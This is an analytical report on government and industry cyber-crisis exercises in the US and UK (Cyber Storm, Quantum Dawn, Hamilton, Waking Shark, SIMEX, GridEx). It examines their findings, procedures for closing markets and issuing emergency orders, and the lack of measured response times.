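Uncertainty about who leads and the slow release of sensitive information appear in all three columns and so look like lasting weaknesses. The flood of emails that overwhelmed US-CERT in 2006 and the confusion over four alert scales in 2008 no longer appear. Those problems may have been solved, or the later scenarios may not have triggered them, as with the reporting routes, which drew no separate finding in 2022 but a long list of complaints two years later.

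Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 public report gives any measured response times. CISA drew its findings from observers' notes, questionnaires and discussions after the exercises, and described speed in phrases such as "critical lost time". All participants in the 2022 exercise vetted the public report before its release. CISA also wrote them a fuller report, unavailable to outsiders, which may include response times.

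Any contact times from the 2022 exercise would have been shorter than in a real emergency, because the planners had compiled a directory of players for the exercise website and held 13 training sessions for players before the start.

The 2024 report ends with a long table of recommendations. Most name who should act, such as CISA or "cloud customers", but none has a deadline, and several are for an agency to "continue" what it already does. After the first Cyber Storm, DHS drew up 66 corrective activities, and auditors could check how many it had completed. That would be hard to do with the 2024 recommendations, because few specify what would count as finished.

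### Cyber Storm X

CISA scheduled the tenth exercise for autumn 2026, twenty years after the first. In the announcement that HSToday republished, CISA expected 2,000 owners and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, from large national companies to local utilities. It listed "AI risks" among current threats, along with geopolitical activity and compromised edge devices, which connect a network to the outside world. It did not name any AI developer as a participant or describe an AI scenario.

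CISA's list of participants in the previous exercise, held in 2024, includes Google and Microsoft, which both build AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The scenario for that exercise concerned cloud accounts. CISA has run separate tabletop exercises on AI incidents.

It is unclear whether Cyber Storm X has taken place. News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no account of it, which is only weak evidence that CISA postponed or cancelled it. CISA issued a press release in the week of the 2020 exercise, but its detailed public reports on the 2022 and 2024 exercises each came out about five months afterwards. At that pace, a report on an exercise held in autumn 2026 would appear in early 2027 or that spring.

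On 13 October CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was also about to launch a tabletop exercise programme for infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. The programme is meant to help operators assess whether they could isolate compromised systems and restore essential services after an attack. Andersen said the wider initiative aimed at "measurable, demonstrable" accountability for keeping those services running. Operators would also need drills on real equipment to find out how long isolation or recovery takes.

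In a strategy published in October, CISA also promised to modernise its exercises and use them to assess readiness (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure*, 2026). The strategy covers the security of new technologies, including superintelligence. CISA followed it in November with internal guidance on major risks, national preparedness and its own ability to respond (DiMolfetta, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, 2026). CISA has given itself 180 days from the strategy's release to submit a plan with measures of success, and that plan could include the response times missing from its reports on the 2022 and 2024 exercises.

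## Quantum Dawn: the US securities industry's exercises

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade association that represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers, runs the securities industry's main national exercise, Quantum Dawn. The Treasury, the regulators and the FBI join it, whereas Cyber Storm is a government exercise that companies join.

According to SIFMA's *QDV After Action Report* (2020), the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) organised the first Quantum Dawn in November 2011. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which clears and settles US share trades, hosted it. SIFMA took over with the second exercise in July 2013.

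SIFMA was an obvious organiser because it already had a role in real emergencies, having set up emergency committees after the September 11 attacks. It later described them to the Treasury Market Practices Group, a panel of bond-market professionals that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sponsors (TMPG 2016). When something goes wrong, staff at SIFMA's command centre first call a small evaluation team. The team can then start regular calls with a committee that in 2016 had over 430 members from more than 150 organisations, including regulators. SIFMA can also convene the committees that recommend whether to close a market.

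Quantum Dawn tests how government agencies fit into the industry's plan, unlike Cyber Storm, in which a federal agency tests how companies fit into a federal plan. SIFMA cannot require agencies to take part, and in 2019 it let regulators and central banks choose between participating and observing. Firms may speak more freely to their own association than to an agency that can fine them, although regulators are often on the same calls. But SIFMA answers to its members rather than to Congress, and no equivalent of GAO checks its corrections.

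SIFMA also lobbies. On 19 July 2013, the day after the second exercise, it called the event a success and urged Congress to protect companies that share information about attacks (Finextra, *Sifma calls for government action after Quantum Dawn cyber security drill*, 2013). It published its findings three months later.

### Scenarios and participants

The early Quantum Dawn exercises concerned the US stock market. Later ones have been international, and their scenarios have moved towards ransomware and the failure of outside suppliers.

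| Exercise | Scenario | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (July 2013) | Attacks on share trading that force the market to close | Over 500 people, about 50 organisations |
| 3 (September 2015) | Attacks on firms and exchanges, then a failure of overnight settlement | Over 650 people, over 80 organisations |
| IV (November 2017) | Malware in payment systems, and false news stories | Over 1,000 people, over 50 organisations |
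| V (November 2019) | Ransomware at large banks on three continents | Over 800 people, over 150 firms and 50 other bodies |
| VI (November 2021) | A state's ransomware attack on a global bank | Over 1,000 people, over 240 financial institutions |
| VII (November 2023) | Long outage of a cloud-hosted trading service | Over 1,000 people, over 170 financial institutions |
| VIII (November 2025) | A hurricane, a cut cable, a clearing outage and a cyberattack | About 1,000 people, over 100 institutions |

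The number of institutions has fallen since 2021, while the number of people has stayed about the same. SIFMA does not explain why, and its counts are rough. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2019) gives over 600 participants for the fifth exercise instead of over 800.

Players in that exercise worked from their own offices and used ordinary email and telephones, but did not touch live trading systems. This resembles a functional exercise as FEMA defines it. SIFMA described the exercise as "not a pass/fail test". Evaluators could have timed the calls, but none of the public reports on the second to eighth exercises includes a response time.

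The fourth exercise came closest to measuring performance. On the first day, attackers tried to break into a "cyber range", a closed practice network that each firm defended with the security tools it used at work. Evaluators measured how well the defenders detected, blocked and removed the attackers. The public report, Deloitte's *Standing Together for Financial Industry Resilience* (2018), omits the scores.

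Since 2021 SIFMA has relied heavily on polls of participants. In the *Quantum Dawn VI After-Action Report*, about 97 per cent of respondents said their firms could recover critical data within their own time limits "under normal circumstances". This result does not show whether they could do so during a ransomware attack.

The seventh exercise raised a similar problem. A service that the whole industry used to trade US government bonds, run by a fictional company called Mammoth, went offline. SIFMA reported that 98 per cent of firms had plans for losing a critical supplier, and that 80 per cent said their plans could cope with outages of 24 hours or more. It also warned that recovery from ransomware may take days or weeks. The 80 per cent could therefore include firms that can manage for only a day, whose plans would not last through such a recovery.

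### Closing or keeping open a market

Closing a market in an emergency stops people from trading on false prices, but it also prevents them from selling what they own. SIFMA's list of past closures, which TMPG (2014) attached to its minutes, shows only two emergencies since 1990 that shut both the bond market and the New York Stock Exchange: the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The people who decide whether to close markets therefore have little chance to practise outside exercises.

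SIFMA built its 2013 exercise around the decision whether to close the markets. In the scenario described in *Quantum Dawn 2* (2013), attackers used stolen administrator accounts to start automatic selling of certain shares, then issued fake press releases to make the price falls look genuine. They also corrupted the code of a widely used financial application. SIFMA's Market Response Committee met and decided that the markets should close.

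The designers had planned the attacks to force a closure by the end of the exercise. The committee showed that it could reach a decision, but it had no real chance to show that it could distinguish a crisis that warranted closure from one that did not. Another objective was to find out when the committee would decide. SIFMA did not publish the time, which would have meant little because the exercise compressed several trading days into six hours.

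In its report, SIFMA recommended making the procedures for opening and closing markets permanent. By September 2014, SIFMA had two new standing committees, one for shares and one for bonds. According to the TMPG's minutes, discussions after Hurricane Sandy were part of the reason. The minutes do not mention the exercise, so it is hard to say how much Quantum Dawn contributed.

Each committee had representatives from 36 or 37 firms, and 18 exchanges, clearing organisations, regulators and other bodies also had seats. Every firm named a main representative and a backup, both senior enough to speak for it. SIFMA also wrote a running order for the bond committee's calls:

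1. SIFMA's staff open the call and take a roll call.
2. They or officials describe the emergency.
3. The New York Fed reports on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for same-day transfers of money and securities. Clearing organisations then report any delays.
4. Officials say whether the emergency affects government bond auctions or the Fed's own trading.
5. Firms say whether they can operate.
6. The committee discusses what to do, and SIFMA's staff sum up.

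SIFMA expected more than 100 people on some calls. Members of the TMPG warned that committees this large might struggle to make decisions, and suggested subgroups. SIFMA later formed a core group of ten people to advise on whether to hold a call and to lead the calls. It also scheduled test calls for every January and July to check that it could notify and connect the members, although they know the dates in advance.

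SIFMA also simplified the decision. In 2014 the bond committee was supposed to weigh several things, including whether other markets had closed and how badly a disaster had damaged New York's power, telephones and transport. Under the policy that SIFMA (2019) published, if Fedwire is working, SIFMA will not recommend closing the bond market in an emergency and does not expect to convene the committee. If Fedwire fails, the committee meets. This should save a lot of time, since the New York Fed can quickly say whether Fedwire is working and nobody has to debate how severe the disaster is.

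For shares, the committee needs more information. Under its 2016 procedure, SIFMA checks whether the main exchanges, the price feeds, DTCC, and the telephone and power connections are working. If one has failed and SIFMA does not expect it to recover within about two hours, the committee meets. After an act of war or a cyberattack, it can meet immediately. The two-hour period comes from federal rules on market systems and applies to the broken system, not to the committee's discussion, for which the 2014 slides specify only "a reasonable period of time".

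SIFMA only makes recommendations on closing markets. For shares, the exchanges make the final decision. Bonds mostly trade directly between firms, so there is no single exchange to shut, and SIFMA publishes a recommendation for firms to follow. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, can all ask SIFMA to convene a committee. If the bond committee cannot meet, SIFMA's chief executive may issue the recommendation alone, so the industry can act in an emergency without first assembling 36 firms.

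The decision gets less attention in the public reports after 2013. The third exercise instead tested how to keep the market running. SIFMA's *Standing together for financial industry cyber resilience* (2015) describes a scenario where malware disrupted settlement, the step in which buyers and sellers exchange shares for money. The malware struck after firms had received their end-of-day reports, so their records looked correct, but 80 to 90 per cent of settlements then failed. SIFMA recommended new plans for attacks on clearing organisations and other central bodies.

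The 2025 scenario would have been a good test of the newer policy. In the scenario, a category 5 hurricane struck near New Jersey and Long Island. This could have justified a closure under the 2014 guidance, but under the 2019 policy the bond market would stay open as long as Fedwire worked. The scenario also included a cyberattack on a clearing house, which could have brought the share committee together at once. SIFMA's public report does not mention either committee or any discussion of closing a market.

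### Calls, public agencies and executives

Players in the 2013 exercise already had a problem with the government's role, and SIFMA wanted firms to know more about the help that agencies could offer. In 2015 it repeated the request and recommended that firms and agencies agree on thresholds for contacting each other. Without a threshold, a bank's security chief has to guess whether an attack is serious enough to report. However, the FBI and the industry's information-sharing center, FS-ISAC, said that firms had involved them appropriately.

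Deloitte's findings on the fourth exercise were the most critical. It found that the industry's written plans were too complicated for a quick response. Industry-wide calls, including those of SIFMA's market committees, lacked a formal definition and structure, even though SIFMA had written a running order for the committees three years earlier. Deloitte also wanted clearer roles for SIFMA, FS-ISAC and public agencies, though SIFMA could not settle the duties of the Treasury or the FBI. Deloitte asked the US government to explain exactly what information it needed from firms in an emergency.

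After the fifth exercise, SIFMA recommended a global directory of the people who would handle a crisis at firms, regulators and central banks. The sixth exercise's scenario included attacks on regulators, and SIFMA advised firms to have another way to reach a regulator whose systems were down and urged them to join the directory. In 2023 SIFMA promised to maintain the directory, but in 2026 it listed "building/maintaining" one among its next steps, so it is unclear how complete the directory is. None of the reports states how many entries SIFMA has tested by calling the people listed.

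In 2015 SIFMA recommended that senior leaders take a larger part in decisions during a crisis. By 2023 firms were reporting that their plans involved top executives and boards, and many said security managers had a direct line to them. These reports come from a poll in which about 62 per cent of respondents worked in security, resilience or crisis management. Those respondents know what the plan says but may not know whether the chief executive would answer a call at night.

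### Quantum Dawn VIII

The eighth exercise, held from 4 to 6 November 2025, combined a tabletop exercise with discussions inside each firm and, for the first time in the series, expert panels. The aim was to practise for what SIFMA calls a "polycrisis", several emergencies that overlap and make each other worse. SIFMA published its report in March 2026.

The scenario had four parts:

- The hurricane flooded data centres in New Jersey, cut power over a wide area and kept essential staff out of their offices.
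- Someone severed a major communications cable under the Atlantic, which disrupted traffic between New York and Europe.
- Ransomware hit ACME Clearing, a fictional clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers around the world. ACME disconnected itself to protect others, and DTCC cut it off from the US settlement system.
- A foreign state claimed responsibility for the cable and the ransomware on social media, and new malware appeared.

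Firms faced several problems at once and had to decide which got the available people, fuel and generators. A scenario with a single cyberattack would not have forced that choice. But SIFMA describes the disconnection of ACME as part of the scenario, so the players apparently did not have to make the hardest decision, which was when to disconnect it. Disconnecting a clearing house too early could freeze healthy trades, while waiting too long could let the infection spread. An exercise that left this decision to the players could have recorded who made it, what evidence they asked for and how long they took.

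In a poll SIFMA ran during the event, nearly two-thirds of participants were highly confident that their organisation could respond to several crises at once. They were most comfortable with the storm and less comfortable with the cable cut and the clearing outage, because firms had not fully mapped which suppliers they relied on and had done little testing with each other. Only 35 per cent said their essential staff had passes to get through police lines into a closed area. The industry's pass scheme, the Corporate Emergency Access System, was about to end.

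The 35 per cent figure is the more informative of the two because it concerns something a firm can check. People can be confident without good reason, especially if they have never faced four emergencies at once. SIFMA does not publish the wording of the questions or the number of people who answered. About 1,000 people from just over 100 institutions took part, so one large bank might have supplied many of the answers.

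SIFMA advised firms to map their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, and to write crisis duties and access to data into contracts. It wanted them to practise disconnecting from an infected supplier and reconnecting once the supplier had shown evidence that its systems were clean. It also advised them to spread staff and data centres over a wider area and to question assumptions in their plans. Many firms, for example, expect staff to work from home in an emergency, which will not help if their homes have no power.

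For the industry, SIFMA proposed a shared view of which systems were working, based partly on anonymous reports from firms. It also called for formal crisis structures and common measures of resilience, but did not define the measures. Its own next steps, none of which has a deadline, include exploring a replacement for the pass scheme, encouraging firms to adopt the reconnection procedures and sponsoring more exercises. SIFMA could at least repeat the question about credentials in the next exercise to see whether the figure has risen.

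### Who writes the reports

SIFMA hired Deloitte to observe the exercises from 2013 to 2017 and help write the reports. Norwich University Applied Research Institutes designed the scenarios, with a technology company joining it in 2017. Deloitte therefore had some distance from the design, although SIFMA was still the client.

The arrangement has since become less independent. The consultancy Protiviti helped analyse players' feedback in 2019. According to SIFMA (2026), Protiviti and SIFMA jointly developed the 2025 exercise, oversaw it and drew its conclusions. This left the scenario's own writers best placed to say whether it was too easy or gave players information they should have had to find out.

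Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. In 2013 SIFMA published a summary and gave the full report to participants, according to Mondo Visione's *SIFMA Announces Key Findings Of Quantum Dawn 2* (2013). The public reports do not name any firm that failed to answer a call or any agency that gave conflicting instructions, and they do not show which earlier recommendations firms and agencies have carried out. The directory has come up repeatedly since 2020, but the reports do not show whether banks now reach their regulators any faster.

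### The Treasury's Hamilton exercises

The Treasury leads a separate series with the financial industry, called the Hamilton exercises. FS-ISAC's *Exercises* describes them as one-day tabletops that FS-ISAC develops with the Treasury, law enforcement and an industry council. They simulate various attacks, and companies and public bodies take part. The Treasury coordinates them with regulators through a standing committee of federal and state bodies, so the government is more directly involved in designing them than in designing Quantum Dawn.

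Very little about the results is public. The Treasury briefed bank regulators after one exercise, which examined whether a cyberattack could bring down the banking system. FedScoop's *Bank regulators briefed on Treasury-led cyber drill* quotes the official summary, which says the exercise "evaluated the impact of a cyber incident on financial stability". The official who provided the summary declined to add details.

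The Treasury Department's *Readout from a Treasury Spokesperson of the Administration’s Meeting with Financial Regulators* (October 2016) reports that the Treasury had taken part in more than a dozen tabletop exercises with industry in two years, but that passage does not name Quantum Dawn.

In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Treasury officials gathered executives from JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and other banks to practise reaching each other. ProgramBusiness' *Wall Street Banks Quietly Test Cyber Defenses at Treasury’s Direction* reports that they worked through five levels of threat, from minor attacks to a full assault on several banks and critical payment systems. It is not clear whether this was a Hamilton exercise. Insurance Journal's article of the same title (2022) reports that the banks were also sharing information they would once have guarded closely,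 and that the Treasury was declassifying more intelligence for them and giving more of their staff security clearances. Bank employees with clearances can see the evidence behind a warning, so they have one less reason to hesitate before acting on it.

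## Waking Shark and SIMEX: British financial sector exercises

The banks' own supervisor helps organise SIMEX (short for simulation exercise), the main British series, whereas an industry association runs Quantum Dawn. The three public authorities that take part in SIMEX are the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury, which is the finance ministry. The Bank of England is the central bank and, through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The FCA regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Many large firms answer to both the PRA and the FCA.

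### Waking Shark II

An earlier exercise, Waking Shark II, took place in London on 12 November 2013. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England publishes Waking Shark II cyber security exercise results* identifies the organiser as an industry body, the Securities Industry Business Continuity Management Group. Out-Law News (2013) identified the organiser as the bank Credit Suisse, which may have led the work for the group. The Bank of England took part and published the results the following February.

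Keeling's *Waking Shark II Desktop Cyber Exercise Report to participants* puts attendance at about 220, including observers, experts and facilitators. The players came from 14 firms, six providers of market infrastructure, the financial authorities and government agencies. In the scenario, a hostile state attacked the wholesale markets, where banks deal with each other and with large investors. The attackers overwhelmed websites, broke into networks and wiped PCs. Firms received faulty closing prices, which made it hard to calculate their overnight risks, and they had trouble clearing bond trades and making payments through other banks.

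The organisers compressed three days of events into four hours, or about 80 minutes for each simulated day. As in Quantum Dawn 2, response times would have meant little at that pace. Keeling drew the findings from electronic votes during the exercise and feedback forms afterwards.

Participants found that nobody coordinated the industry as a whole. Several groups passed information among their own members, but they had no common channel to institutions outside the core banks, and no single body spoke to the public for the industry. Some participants suggested giving the coordination role to a trade body, possibly the British Bankers' Association (BBA). Keeling's recommendation was only that "consideration will be given" to choosing a coordinator.

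The Cross Market Business Continuity Group, in which senior bankers and officials confer during a crisis, met during the exercise, but some firms thought it should have met earlier. Others felt it had little to do except share information, because nothing yet threatened the whole financial system. Firms evidently had different ideas of what the group was for, and an agreed threshold for convening it would have settled the question beforehand.

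Firms were also unsure how to report to their regulators. The PRA and FCA were both new that year, and some firms did not know that a firm regulated by both had to notify each on a separate form. The report recommended that the two regulators explain the requirement better. Accepting a single form would have saved firms more time in a crisis, and American players asked for something similar in Cyber Storm IX. Some British firms also wanted the authorities to lead the response instead of reacting to events.

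No one reported the attack to the police, although it would have been a crime. Keeling thought this was mainly because no police representatives were present. Players may also have assumed that the police knew from the news coverage, or mistakenly thought that posting details on CISP, a platform where companies and government exchange information about attacks, counted as reporting a crime. The report included a commitment to remind firms that they needed to tell the police. Without police taking part, the exercise could not show whether a bank would have reached the right police unit.

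### SIMEX 2018 and the earlier findings

The latest SIMEX with a public report on its findings took place on 9 November 2018. The Bank of England (2019) reports that the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank chairs jointly with the trade association UK Finance, commissioned the exercise. Twenty-nine of the most important firms and infrastructure providers took part remotely and in real time, along with the three authorities, and met on conference calls as a simulated cyberattack on the sector worsened. This was much closer to a functional exercise than Waking Shark II.

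The exercise tested a fix for one of the problems from 2013. UK Finance, which had absorbed the BBA in 2017, now ran a process for agreeing what the industry would tell the public. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) reports that players produced public statements "in under an hour" and cites this as proof that improvements identified in SIMEX 2016 had worked. It does not mention Waking Shark II, so the link to the 2013 recommendation is plausible but undocumented.

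The one-hour figure is a rare published time, but it is hard to interpret. It covers writing and agreeing a statement, only one of the decisions in a crisis, and the organisers did not say when they started timing. They also did not give the 2016 figure, which would have shown how much faster the process had become. The report does not mention reporting to both regulators or telling the police, so it is unclear whether anyone tested those two fixes.

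Senior people communicated well in the 2018 exercise, but operational staff coordinated less effectively. The organisers proposed reviewing the industry's response plan and adding to it the Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre, where firms and officials assess attacks together. Four years later UK Finance described the centre as part of the plan, so the industry had made at least that change to the written plan.

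The most serious finding was that some participants were much more willing than others to suspend a service when they suspected that data in their systems was wrong. A bank that stops making payments may leave its customers and other banks short of money, while one that carries on may spread false records to other firms. The organisers promised industry guidelines on suspending services in a controlled way.

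Firms were still unsure about the wider effects of such decisions six years later. In the Bank's 2024 cyber stress test, firms modelled how an attack on settlement would affect them. FIN, a financial news site, reports that participants had mature response plans but did not fully understand how much disruption the Bank's Financial Policy Committee would tolerate. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports that the Bank and the PRA asked important firms to consider how their decisions during a disruption could affect financial stability. The American rule of keeping the bond market open if Fedwire works is much easier to apply, but it covers a narrower question.

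After the 2018 live exercise, participants had to explain in writing how they would respond to a long outage at a very large bank. They found they could do little to serve the bank's customers because banks store data in different ways. The organisers planned a playbook for providing services by other means. By 2022 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) had published guidance on how to respond to a firm that cannot operate.

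### Who leads and who meets

The public findings from 2018 cover the industry's coordination but not how well the three authorities worked together. The authorities coordinate through the Authorities' Response Framework. The Treasury owns the framework and the Bank of England maintains it, according to the Bank's *Co-ordinating the response to disruption of financial services*, last updated in April 2024. Firms remain responsible for dealing with disruption to their own services.

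When an incident occurs, the three authorities agree which of them will lead, based on whose legal objectives the incident affects most. The Treasury leads any coordination with the rest of government, including the Cabinet Office Briefing Room (COBR), where ministers and officials handle national emergencies. In a cyberattack, the National Cyber Security Centre joins the authorities and gives firms technical advice.

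Specialists in operational resilience at the three authorities activate the framework, which has three levels:

1. **Monitor.** The authorities watch the situation together.
2. **Engage.** They contact firms actively and may gather data, offer relief or make public statements.
3. **Escalate.** Senior officials meet to direct strategy, including deputy governors of the Bank, the Treasury's second permanent secretary and members of the FCA's executive committee.

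The authorities agree on a lead in each crisis, which lets them choose the one with the most at stake but adds a decision at the start. For example, if a faulty update both stopped card payments and exposed customers' data, the Bank and the FCA could each have a good claim to lead. An exercise could measure how long they take to agree, but the Bank has not published such a figure.

The industry has a matching plan, the Sector Response Framework. The Cross Market Business Continuity Group, which the Bank chairs, sits at the top. Below it, UK Finance's continuity committee keeps members informed, the cyber centre assesses attacks, and Cash Services deals with the supply of banknotes and coins. The order in which these groups are called depends on what has gone wrong, so UK Finance does not describe a fixed one. The response to a cyberattack might start with the cyber centre, whereas a shortage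 of banknotes would involve Cash Services first.

In 2022 only people working in the industry could obtain the document on what triggers each group. CMORG issued a public summary two years later. According to UK Finance's *Launch Sector Response Framework (SRF) Summary* (2024), the summary sets out the triggers, the escalation points and who can join each group. It was meant for everyone from chief executives to incident managers, many of whom would not have known about the groups. The summary partly addresses the 2013 disagreement over when the senior group should meet.

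### Exercises since 2018

SIMEX resumed in 2022 after a break during the pandemic. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022) reports that 50 regulated firms took part over two days. Before the exercise, CMORG ran a campaign to remind firms of its response plans and guidance. That probably made the exercise better practice, but it also made it a weaker test of what firms would remember without a reminder.

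The 2024 exercise, described in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), simulated an infrastructure failure so severe that the whole financial sector would have to shut down and restart. The Bank appears not to have published findings from either exercise, so outsiders cannot tell whether operational staff now coordinate better or whether firms agree more closely on when to suspend a service.

In October 2026 CMORG simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that part of Google Cloud's London region failed just after 7 a.m. on 20 October and stayed down for about eight hours. Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours, and some customers of Lloyds and HSBC could not log in. The Bank can now compare the simulation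 with a real outage, including when each response group met and how soon Google's staff gave banks useful information.

The Bank also planned an exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once. This could test the part of the arrangement that the 2018 findings left out. Business Quarter mentions no AI developer among the participants. The Bank intends to include a frontier AI scenario in a stress test of firms in 2027. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that more sophisticated AI agents and freely downloadable models were making cyberattacks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

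### Contacts between countries

When a large bank fails, authorities in several countries may need to contact each other as well as the bank. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G7 countries practised this on 18 May 2026, in a scenario where attackers struck all seven countries. HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes the exercise as a test of improvements identified in earlier exercises and workshops. The Cyber Expert Group also adopted a plan to hold exercises more often.

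The Treasury called the exercise a success but did not name the improvements or say how long it took one country's officials to reach another's. Its announcement is good evidence that the authorities rehearse together, but not that they can reach each other quickly. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 CEG Fundamental Elements CCIRR 2025* (2025) covers what a test of how quickly they can do so would need, suggesting that authorities and firms set thresholds for activating a joint response and consider how senior its members should be.

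### The supervisor as organiser

The British exercises provide little evidence that a supervisor gets better attendance than a trade association, although firms might be expected to attend to avoid offending the supervisor. All the major wholesale banks attended Waking Shark II, which bankers organised. More firms took part in SIMEX in 2022 than in 2018, but the Bank of England helped organise both, so the increase is not evidence that its involvement improves attendance.

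The Bank also does not always compel firms to attend. FIN describes the 2024 cyber stress test as voluntary. Reuters, in the Miami Herald (2026), reports that participation in a financial stress test was voluntary for asset managers because the Bank does not regulate them. This implies that regulated firms have less choice, but it is not evidence that the Bank has ever forced one to join SIMEX. A bank may find it hard to refuse an invitation from its supervisor even when participation is voluntary.

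Clearing houses offer a useful comparison because an industry body now coordinates their joint exercise, in which they practise responding to the bankruptcy of a large member. According to EIN Presswire's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation*, British and German authorities first organised the exercise, and the industry body took over coordination in 2023. Attendance did not depend on having a regulator in charge, as participation rose from 32 clearing houses that year to 38 in 2025. Regulators remained closely involved, however. They advised on the design, surveyed the participants and pushed for a new part on moving clients to a healthy firm, which most clearing houses chose to include.

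The evidence on follow-up is a little stronger. After the 2022 cyber stress test, two Bank officials, Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), sent *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* to the senior managers responsible for operations at regulated firms. They strongly urged all of them to consider the findings, including those whose firms had not taken part. They wanted firms to use the findings when carrying out existing resilience policies, which supervisors oversee. SIFMA can send its members similar advice, but it does not supervise them.

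Even so, this pressure was not binding. After SIMEX 2018 the organisers left each firm to handle its own lessons, and UK Finance states that CMORG's guidance is voluntary and that supervisors do not expect firms to follow it. The Bank said that the industry had carried out the recommendations from the 2016 exercise. But the Bank jointly chairs the group that commissions the exercises, and it published no list of completed actions that outsiders could check, whereas GAO did for Cyber Storm.

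Keeling wrote that the size of the audience, "and possibly the presence of the Authorities", tended to stifle discussion in 2013. This is direct but weak evidence that firms may hold back in front of a supervisor, because people also speak less freely in a room of 220 and Keeling did not report how many participants had complained. Participants suggested smaller breakout sessions, which would reduce the audience but would address the presence of the authorities only if officials stayed out of some of them.

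In the 2018 SIMEX exercise, firms were open enough to reveal that they disagreed about suspending services, even though the authorities were taking part. They may have felt safe because the public report named no firm. Nobody appears to have compared what firms disclose with and without their supervisor present, so it is unknown how much the supervisor's presence matters.

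## GridEx: practising emergency orders to electricity companies

In the financial exercises, committees recommended closing markets and each firm decided whether to suspend its own services. In electricity, by contrast, section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015, lets the Secretary of Energy order private companies to take emergency measures once the President has declared a grid security emergency. No President appears to have declared one, so officials and companies can practise these orders only in exercises.

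GridEx is the largest of these. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, runs it every two years through the industry's ISAC, the E-ISAC. The fourth GridEx, in November 2017, was the first after the law passed. The Department of Energy (2017) took part and described the series as a test of how well the sector responds to "grid security emergencies", the law's term.

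### From declaration to compliance

A grid security emergency can arise from a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm that disrupts the grid or is about to. The law then sets out these steps:

1. The President identifies the emergency in a written directive to the Secretary and promptly notifies Congress.
2. The Secretary consults the companies that would receive the order, federal agencies, the authorities in Canada and Mexico, and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which utility chief executives deal with the government.
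3. The Secretary issues the order, with or without notice or a hearing. It can apply to NERC, its regional bodies, or any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure.
4. The companies carry it out. If obeying the order makes a company break a reliability standard, the law does not treat that as a violation.
5. The order expires after 15 days at most. The Secretary can renew it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the President confirms in writing each time that the emergency continues or that the measures are still necessary.

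The decision time therefore includes the President's decision, the Secretary's decision and a consultation between them. The Secretary has to consult only as far as is practicable given the urgency. In a fast-moving attack, officials could lawfully skip most of the consultation, even though they would know least about the state of the grid at that point.

The law also allows the Secretary to give key company staff temporary access to classified information about the emergency, which addresses a problem that slowed players in Cyber Storm. Officials would still need a secure way to show them the information.

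Congress gave the Energy Department 180 days to write procedures for using the power quickly. The department published its final rule in January 2018, about two years after the law passed and two months after the 2017 GridEx. Players that November therefore rehearsed with unfinished procedures, much as Cyber Storm players had with the draft national plan in 2010.

### Distributed play and the executive tabletop

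GridEx has two parts. In the two-day distributed play, utilities work from their own sites and use their own emergency plans to respond to simulated attacks. Planners at each utility can adapt the common scenario to their own network. Distributed play is close to a functional exercise, since nobody switches off real lines. In the executive tabletop, chief executives and senior officials discuss decisions that no single utility could take, including emergency orders.

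Distributed play is large. According to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*, more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, including gas and telecommunications companies and the US and Canadian governments, took part in November 2023. The American Public Power Association (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities, reports that over 370 organisations took part in the next exercise, 48 per cent more.

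The two parts of the exercise cover different stages of an emergency order. In the tabletop, executives can discuss whether to issue an order and what it should contain, while the people who would have to carry it out are in distributed play. In 2017 the five-hour tabletop was on the second day of distributed play. In 2025 it was on 20 November, the day after distributed play ended, so an order agreed in the tabletop could no longer reach a control room during the exercise. Exercise controllers could have sent the utilities a ready-made order earlier, which would have tested how they carried it out but not how long the government took to produce it.

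Distributed play produces records that could help to measure speed. In the 2017 exercise, utilities submitted 244 of the Energy Department's emergency report forms and 132 of NERC's. These totals show only that utilities reported. But the department requires a report within an hour for the most serious events, so evaluators could compare the time of each form with the time of the inject that prompted it. NERC accepts the department's form in place of its own, which spares utilities some of the repeated reporting that players complained about in Cyber Storm IX.

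### Why the Secretary needs the operators

The main risk with an emergency order is that the people writing it may not know enough about the grid. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and power flows along every available path, so a change in one place can overload equipment somewhere else. Staff in utility control rooms and at reliability coordinators monitor these flows. Reliability coordinators oversee the grid across whole regions and can direct the utilities in them.

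Suppose attackers have damaged several substations, and the Secretary orders a utility to keep supplying a naval base at full power. The one remaining line to the base is already near its limit. If the operators obey, the line may overheat, and its protective equipment will then disconnect it. The base loses power, and the electricity the line was carrying shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also fail. The operators could have kept the base running by first disconnecting a nearby suburb, but the order did not mention this, and they may hesitate to cut power to thousands of homes without clear permission.

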